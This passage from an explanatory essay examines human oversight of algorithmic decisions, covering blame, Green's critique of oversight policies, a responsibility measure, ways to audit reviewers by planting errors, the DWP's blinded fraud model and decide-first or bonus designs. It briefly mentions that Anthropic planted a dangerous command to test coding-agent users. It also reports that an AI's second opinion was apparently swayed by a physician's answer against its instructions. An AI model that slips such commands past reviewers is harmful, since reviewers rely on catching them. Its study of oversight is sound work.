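Such a doctor may be what Elish (2019) calls a *moral crumple zone*. She compares the human operator to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what the system did, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel had gone out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve was closed. The light gave them only one bit of information, which was whether the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but much of the blame still fell on them.

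A nurse who gets mostly false sepsis alerts could also be blamed. Sooner or later she will dismiss a correct one, and the hospital's records will show that the software warned her.

Elish's argument applies to people who had limited control, so it doesn't excuse everyone who works with a machine. A police investigator who treats a face match as proof can fairly be blamed if he had the time and authority to look for other evidence. Deciding whether to blame someone therefore requires finding out how much time, information and authority they had. People also seem to check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result, so taking all responsibility away from them could make automation bias worse.

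*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of a bad algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision, and the official then takes the blame for the agency's choice. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review the plan.

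The evidence on the first objection is more mixed than Green's summary suggests. Allegheny County's child-protection workers caught some of the wrong scores, and a few of the mid-Atlantic judges improved on their algorithm. Most of those judges did worse than the algorithm, which is closer to what Green would predict. But if an agency abandons the algorithm because it can't prove that its oversight works, those judges will decide alone, perhaps with worse results.

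Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) offer another partial reply in *Humans in the Loop*, arguing that people can have several roles in an automated process besides correcting errors. A person can listen to someone's side of the story, explain a decision or slow the process down. An official who never improves a score's accuracy might still be worth having for these reasons. But the agency would then have to state those reasons, and couldn't also present her as the safeguard against mistakes.

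Green's second objection survives both replies. The Home Office's defence of its biased face-search tool, that people check every match, is a good example.

### How much did the person contribute?

Arguments about blame would be easier to settle if someone could measure how much a person contributed to a decision. Douer and Meyer (2020) proposed a way to do this in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction With Automation*. They define a person's responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about the final action that remains once we know what the system did:

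responsibility = H(action, given the system's output) / H(action)

H stands for *entropy*, the average uncertainty in bits. The person's responsibility ranges from 0, when we can predict exactly what she will do from the output, to 1, or 100%, when knowing the output doesn't reduce our uncertainty about what she will do.

Suppose a program flags 500 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer decides which ones to investigate. She departs from the program equally often in flagged and unflagged cases, so she investigates 500 in total. Without the program's output, predicting her action on a case is like predicting a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If she departs from the program 10% of the time, the uncertainty that remains once we know the output is

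−0.1 × log₂(0.1) − 0.9 × log₂(0.9) = 0.47 bits

and her responsibility is 0.47 / 1, or 47%.

| How often she departs from the program | Her responsibility |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 2% of cases | 14% |
| 10% of cases | 47% |
| 50% of cases | 100% |

The measure can show that a reviewer who signed every decision contributed almost nothing to them. But it counts good and bad departures from the program alike, so the reviewer in the last row might be an expert ignoring a useless program or someone deciding at random.

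This measure can also be unfair in the other direction. A doctor who studies every scan and nearly always agrees with an excellent program gets a low figure, because her decisions would be easy to predict from its output. The figure is reasonable as a measure of what she added, but it would be a poor reason to say she hadn't done her job, or to excuse her if she had stopped looking.

In *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021), Douer and Meyer compared their measure of responsibility with how responsible people felt. Participants classified items with help from systems of different quality. Their feelings of responsibility mostly rose and fell with the responsibility the model predicted, so they had a fair sense of when they were contributing. The exception was people who were bad at the task and had a very good system. They relied on the system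 less than they should have, so they took on too much responsibility and their results suffered.

In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2022), Douer and Meyer had one person do a task with an automated system while another watched. Those doing the task tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system more than to their own limits. The observers didn't take enough account of what the system could do when they judged how responsible the other person was. Managers and jurors also judge other people's decisions, and they may blame someone for trusting a system that she was right to trust.

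## How can one test for real judgment, and what helps to keep it?

A careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same agreement rate, as the first section's example of two reviewers showed. Suppose a system answers yes or no in 1,000 cases and is right in 900. Two reviewers, Ann and Ben, each override 50 of its answers. Ann reads the files, while Ben overrides at random. Because most of the system's answers are right, most of Ben's overrides are mistakes.

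| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Right answers spoiled | 10 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Final decisions that are right | 930 | 860 |

The organisation gains 30 right decisions by employing Ann and loses 40 by employing Ben.

Ann overrides 40% of wrong answers and about 1% of right ones, while Ben overrides 5% of each. An auditor needs both rates to test for judgment, because someone who rejects everything also catches every error. Even Ann is far from a complete safeguard, since she lets 60 of the 100 errors through.

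### What would the reviewer have decided alone?

When a reviewer accepts a wrong output, she may have deferred to it or made the same mistake independently. To tell which, an auditor needs the decision she makes on the same case without seeing the output.

People who agree with an AI's wrong prediction may also have been wrong without it. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists read the same cases with and without an AI, four weeks apart. With the AI, their diagnoses matched its wrong predictions 93 times. In 81 of those, the diagnosis had also been wrong without the AI, so at most 12 errors appeared to be caused by the AI.

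Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, describe two measures based on a person's unaided decision. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person kept her answer when she was right on her own and the AI was wrong. *Relative AI reliance* is the share in which she switched when she was wrong on her own and the AI was right. Ideally, both would be 100%.

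*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports an experiment in which 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion.

| Before and after seeing the AI's answer | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 109 | 1,131 |
| Right, then wrong | 94 | 62 |
| Wrong, then right | 19 | 200 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 264 | 281 |

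When the AI was wrong, people ended up wrong 74% of the time, but this overstates how much they deferred to it, because in most of those cases they had already been wrong. When they started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 109 of 203 cases (relative self-reliance of 54%). When they started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to the right one in only 200 of 481 cases (relative AI reliance of 42%). Chen and colleagues emphasise overreliance, but their participants also often relied on the AI too little.

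Researchers nearly always ask for the unaided decision just before they show the AI's answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found this procedure in 20 of 22 studies, and 20 of the 22 used novices. Most workplaces show the AI's answer straight away. Deciding first can change how people use an AI, so people in these studies may be more independent than they would be at work. A gap of several weeks between readings, as in the pathology study, avoids this problem but doubles the work.

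### How to audit a flagging system

An employer can calculate override rates only where it eventually learns the right answer. To get such cases, it can take closed files that turned out to be harmless, flag them, and put them in the ordinary queue. It can also add randomly chosen cases that the system didn't flag. Reviewers know the queue contains tests, but not which cases they are. Afterwards, a colleague rereads a sample of the decided cases without seeing the flag or the original answer.

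Twenty planted wrong flags would be enough to tell Ann from Ben. On average, she would catch eight and he would catch one. With a pass mark of four, each would land on the wrong side only about 2% of the time. But the employer would need nearly 400 planted flags per reviewer to reliably distinguish someone who catches 40% of wrong flags from someone who catches 50%. Anthropic planted one dangerous command per person in its test of coding-agent users, which was enough to assess the group but not any individual.

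Random unflagged cases are less useful for finding what the system missed. In the earlier screening example, 20 of 8,840 unflagged people had the condition, so reviewers would have to read about 440 unflagged files to find one. But because nearly all unflagged cases are harmless, they can also be used as wrong flags to test reviewers. They make an easy test, since the program gave most of them low scores. Cases from just below the threshold are harder and probably more like the program's real false alarms.

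Colleagues who reread decisions can learn more about a reviewer from overrides than from agreements. Of Ann's 50 overrides, 40 were justified, compared with five of Ben's. Their agreements differ much less, with errors in about 6% of hers and 10% of his. In a sample of 200 agreements from each reviewer, a colleague would find around 13 errors for Ann and 20 for Ben, and chance could easily produce that gap. The employer still has to sample agreements, because they contain the errors that both the system and the reviewer missed.

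### What planting errors costs

If each file takes five minutes, 20 planted flags take 100 minutes of a reviewer's time, and other people in a live queue wait longer. Planted flags can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Adding 100 wrong flags to the 1,160 in the screening example barely changes the error rate, because most of those flags were already wrong. But if a system makes only 20 errors in 1,000 flags, 20 planted ones double the number of wrong flags, and reviewers may become more alert than usual. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues used a much larger share of wrong suggestions. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all right, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

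Tests on live cases raise the most serious ethical problems. A false flag could delay someone's benefit payment or lead to a needless scan. Testing for omission errors is worse, because the employer would have to hide a correct warning about a real patient. Closed cases avoid both dangers, as long as nobody acts on the reviewer's answer and the test results stay out of real records and training data.

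Employers also deceive their staff when they plant errors, even if they announce the practice in general terms. Reviewers who expect punishment for each missed test may start rejecting flags to protect themselves, which would harm people in real cases. It seems fairer to use the results to change workloads or thresholds first, especially if most staff miss the same errors.

A hospital could instead test clinicians outside live work. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training them in simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. This puts no patient at risk and needs little deception, but clinicians have more time and more reason to be suspicious in a training session than at the end of a shift.

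### A fraud model whose staff can't see the flag

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already mixes random cases into a live queue. New claimants of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for an advance before their first payment. A model scores these requests for fraud risk and sends the riskiest to a member of staff, who decides whether to pay.

The department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), confirms that staff receive a mix of high-risk and control-group cases. They see no risk rating, and nobody tells them that the model made the referral. The department says this is to guard against human bias. The campaign group Foxglove describes a similar arrangement in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*.

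The blinding makes one of the department's figures more convincing. The department reports that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk, based on staff decisions about both sets of cases. If staff had known which cases the model had picked, they could have produced that result by rejecting those cases more readily. Because they didn't know, they must have been responding to something in the files.

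That is evidence that staff aren't simply copying the model, but it doesn't show that their decisions are right. The department counts a referral as correct when a member of staff refuses the payment. If the model refers claims because of a harmless feature that staff also distrust, the resulting refusals make the model look accurate. An independent review of refusals and approvals would test this, but the department's papers don't describe one.

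The comparison revealed problems with the model. It was more likely to refer claims from non-UK nationals than from UK nationals, yet staff were no more likely to reject those claims. For some age groups, the model referred people more often but staff confirmed fraud less often. The department promised to retrain the model.

When the model refers a claimant's request and staff then approve it, the median delay is one day compared with automatic approval. People in the control group presumably face a similar wait, although nothing about their claims looked suspicious and they may need the money for food or rent. Outsiders can't judge whether the department has struck a good balance, because it withholds how often the model is used from its public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

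### Deciding before seeing the output

An employer that finds too many people like Ben could ask reviewers to decide before they see the system's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of slowing people down. Their 199 participants, all members of the public working online, looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

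Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its reasons immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the suggestion. The table groups those three designs together because their results didn't differ significantly.

| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI shown immediately | Answer first, wait or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
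| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The slower designs more than tripled the success rate on meals where the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy didn't improve because, by a rough calculation, people lost about 5 percentage points on the meals where the AI was right, which cancelled out the gain. People found the slower designs more complex. Across all the designs, they tended to do worst on the AI's errors with the systems they liked best, so an employer that chooses software by staff satisfaction may choose badly. The benefits of the slower designs seemed greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking.

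The best test with professionals is *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. The AI showed a score for every finding and a red triangle beside those it scored at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and triangles immediately, and the other eight saw them only after recording their own answers.

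The triangle added no information, since the score was already on the screen. Yet at the 60% threshold, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI immediately and by 11 points among those who decided first. The second group had nearly always settled on an answer before seeing the triangle, so most of their 11-point jump probably reflects the X-rays themselves, and the triangle's own effect may have been closer to 13 points. A flag added to a score is therefore likely to have some influence of its own. Most of the effect was on findings that weren't critical to the animal's health. For critical findings, it made little difference whether radiologists saw the AI immediately or decided first.

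Radiologists who decided first were no more accurate than the others (about 90% against 91%). On the findings where experts are most likely to agree, they did slightly better when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% against 96%), but with so few radiologists these differences could be due to chance.

They also made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and kept about 95% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's flags. They may have been confident in their answers, or reluctant to reopen a finished job. The extra step didn't measurably slow them down, but they felt it did. They rated the AI's help with speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group, and called its advice useful for 17% of images, compared with 36%.

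PRAIM's alert after the first reading changed radiologists' minds much more often, perhaps because it appeared only for the most suspicious scans and required them to confirm or change their answer. A reviewer may pay more attention to a rare interruption than to a page of 33 scores that mostly match what she has just written.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer is harder to justify when the AI is more accurate than they are. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US physicians difficult written cases and a version of GPT-4 that offered full diagnostic opinions. Physicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they answered first, a difference that could be chance. Both groups beat the 75% that physicians scored without AI, but the AI alone scored 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to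 a patient, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. They were also about a minute faster per case, though that difference could be chance too.

The AI's second opinion may not have been independent either. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the program along with the case. The researchers had told the program to analyse the case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should withhold the physician's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own.

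### Paying people to think for themselves

As the maze experiments suggested, reviewers may follow an AI because checking isn't worth their while. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that this can happen even if a reviewer is perfectly rational and knows how accurate she and the AI are. She will accept the AI's answer whenever

AI's chance of being right ≥ her own chance − cost of effort / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

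Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and the effort of solving the case feels like losing 0.6 pence. The last term is then 0.1. If she would be right 79% of the time and the AI is right 70% of the time, she will accept the AI's answer, even though her employer would prefer her to do the work. Solving the case herself would earn her an average of 0.54 pence more, which is less than the 0.6 pence of effort.

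The obvious remedy is to pay people a bonus for working independently. Holstein and colleagues tried this on 180 members of the public, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. They could accept the AI's answer for each image or solve it themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had solved the image themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

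| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Right answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |

The bonuses clearly changed how people worked, but the evidence that they improved decisions is weak. Holstein and colleagues report that the differences in accuracy are statistically significant, but their method gives some participants more weight than others. With an ordinary calculation for 60 people per group, even the 7-point gain on images where people tend to beat the AI could be due to chance.

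The last row of the table shows how easily such a bonus can reward the appearance of judgment. One participant admitted to solving images for the bonus even when the AI was right. Some of those matching answers must have been honest, since two people working independently can both recognise a bear, but an employer can't tell which ones from the payment records. The targeted bonus also made the task more mentally demanding, and people completed fewer images.

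Nobody in this experiment was a professional, and most doctors and caseworkers aren't paid for each right answer. They do have other incentives, such as production targets. By the same formula, if a manager rewards only the number of files closed, the reward for accuracy is close to zero, so people have reason to accept the AI's answer even when checking it would take little effort.

### Time and workload

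The evidence is mixed on whether giving reviewers more time helps. In the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, wrong advice did more harm under time pressure because the experts moved their estimates closer to the AI's. But time pressure also made their unaided work worse, and the AI's advice offset some of that harm. If an employer can't give reviewers more time, taking the AI away might therefore make their decisions worse. Rosbach and colleagues also cite earlier research that reached opposite conclusions about whether time pressure makes people depend more on automation.

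None of these experiments varied how many cases a reviewer had to handle in a day. The falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers suggests that long queues do harm, but getting used to safe commands could also explain it. A hospital or benefits office could test this cheaply by randomly assigning some staff to shorter queues and comparing how many planted errors each group catches. Shorter queues would mean reviewing fewer cases or adding staff.

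### Which of these methods need a coarse output?

The DWP's blinding works because staff see so little. If they saw a risk score of 4% on one claim and 81% on another, they could guess which came from the control group. Planting errors is also easier with a bare flag, because an auditor only has to add or remove it. A false score has to look plausible beside the file, and a false explanation has to cite features that a reviewer can check. For scores and explanations, auditors could reuse the system's real past errors, if they have enough of them.

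When reviewers see full scores, they can beat chance just by rejecting the flags closest to the threshold. The auditor then has to compare right and wrong flags with similar scores, which takes many more cases.

Deciding first works with any output that can be held back until the reviewer has decided. The veterinary radiologists eventually saw scores as well as flags, and the physicians saw whole written opinions. The method is harder to use when a flag determines which cases reach the reviewer. A content moderator knows before she reads a post that it was flagged. Mixing in random unflagged posts would help, because she could no longer assume that every post in her queue was suspicious.

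The targeted bonus requires someone to know where the AI is unsure, and a flag doesn't provide that information. The experiment showed participants the AI's confidence in four bands. An employer could instead hide the confidence and announce only which cases carry a bonus, but reviewers would soon learn that a bonus means the AI is unsure, so the bonus would work as another flag.

Extra time could help reviewers with any kind of output, but they may need more of it when the output is coarse, because an alert without a marked location means they must search the whole scan. A hospital that replaces marked images with such alerts and keeps the same schedule may therefore get less checking than before.
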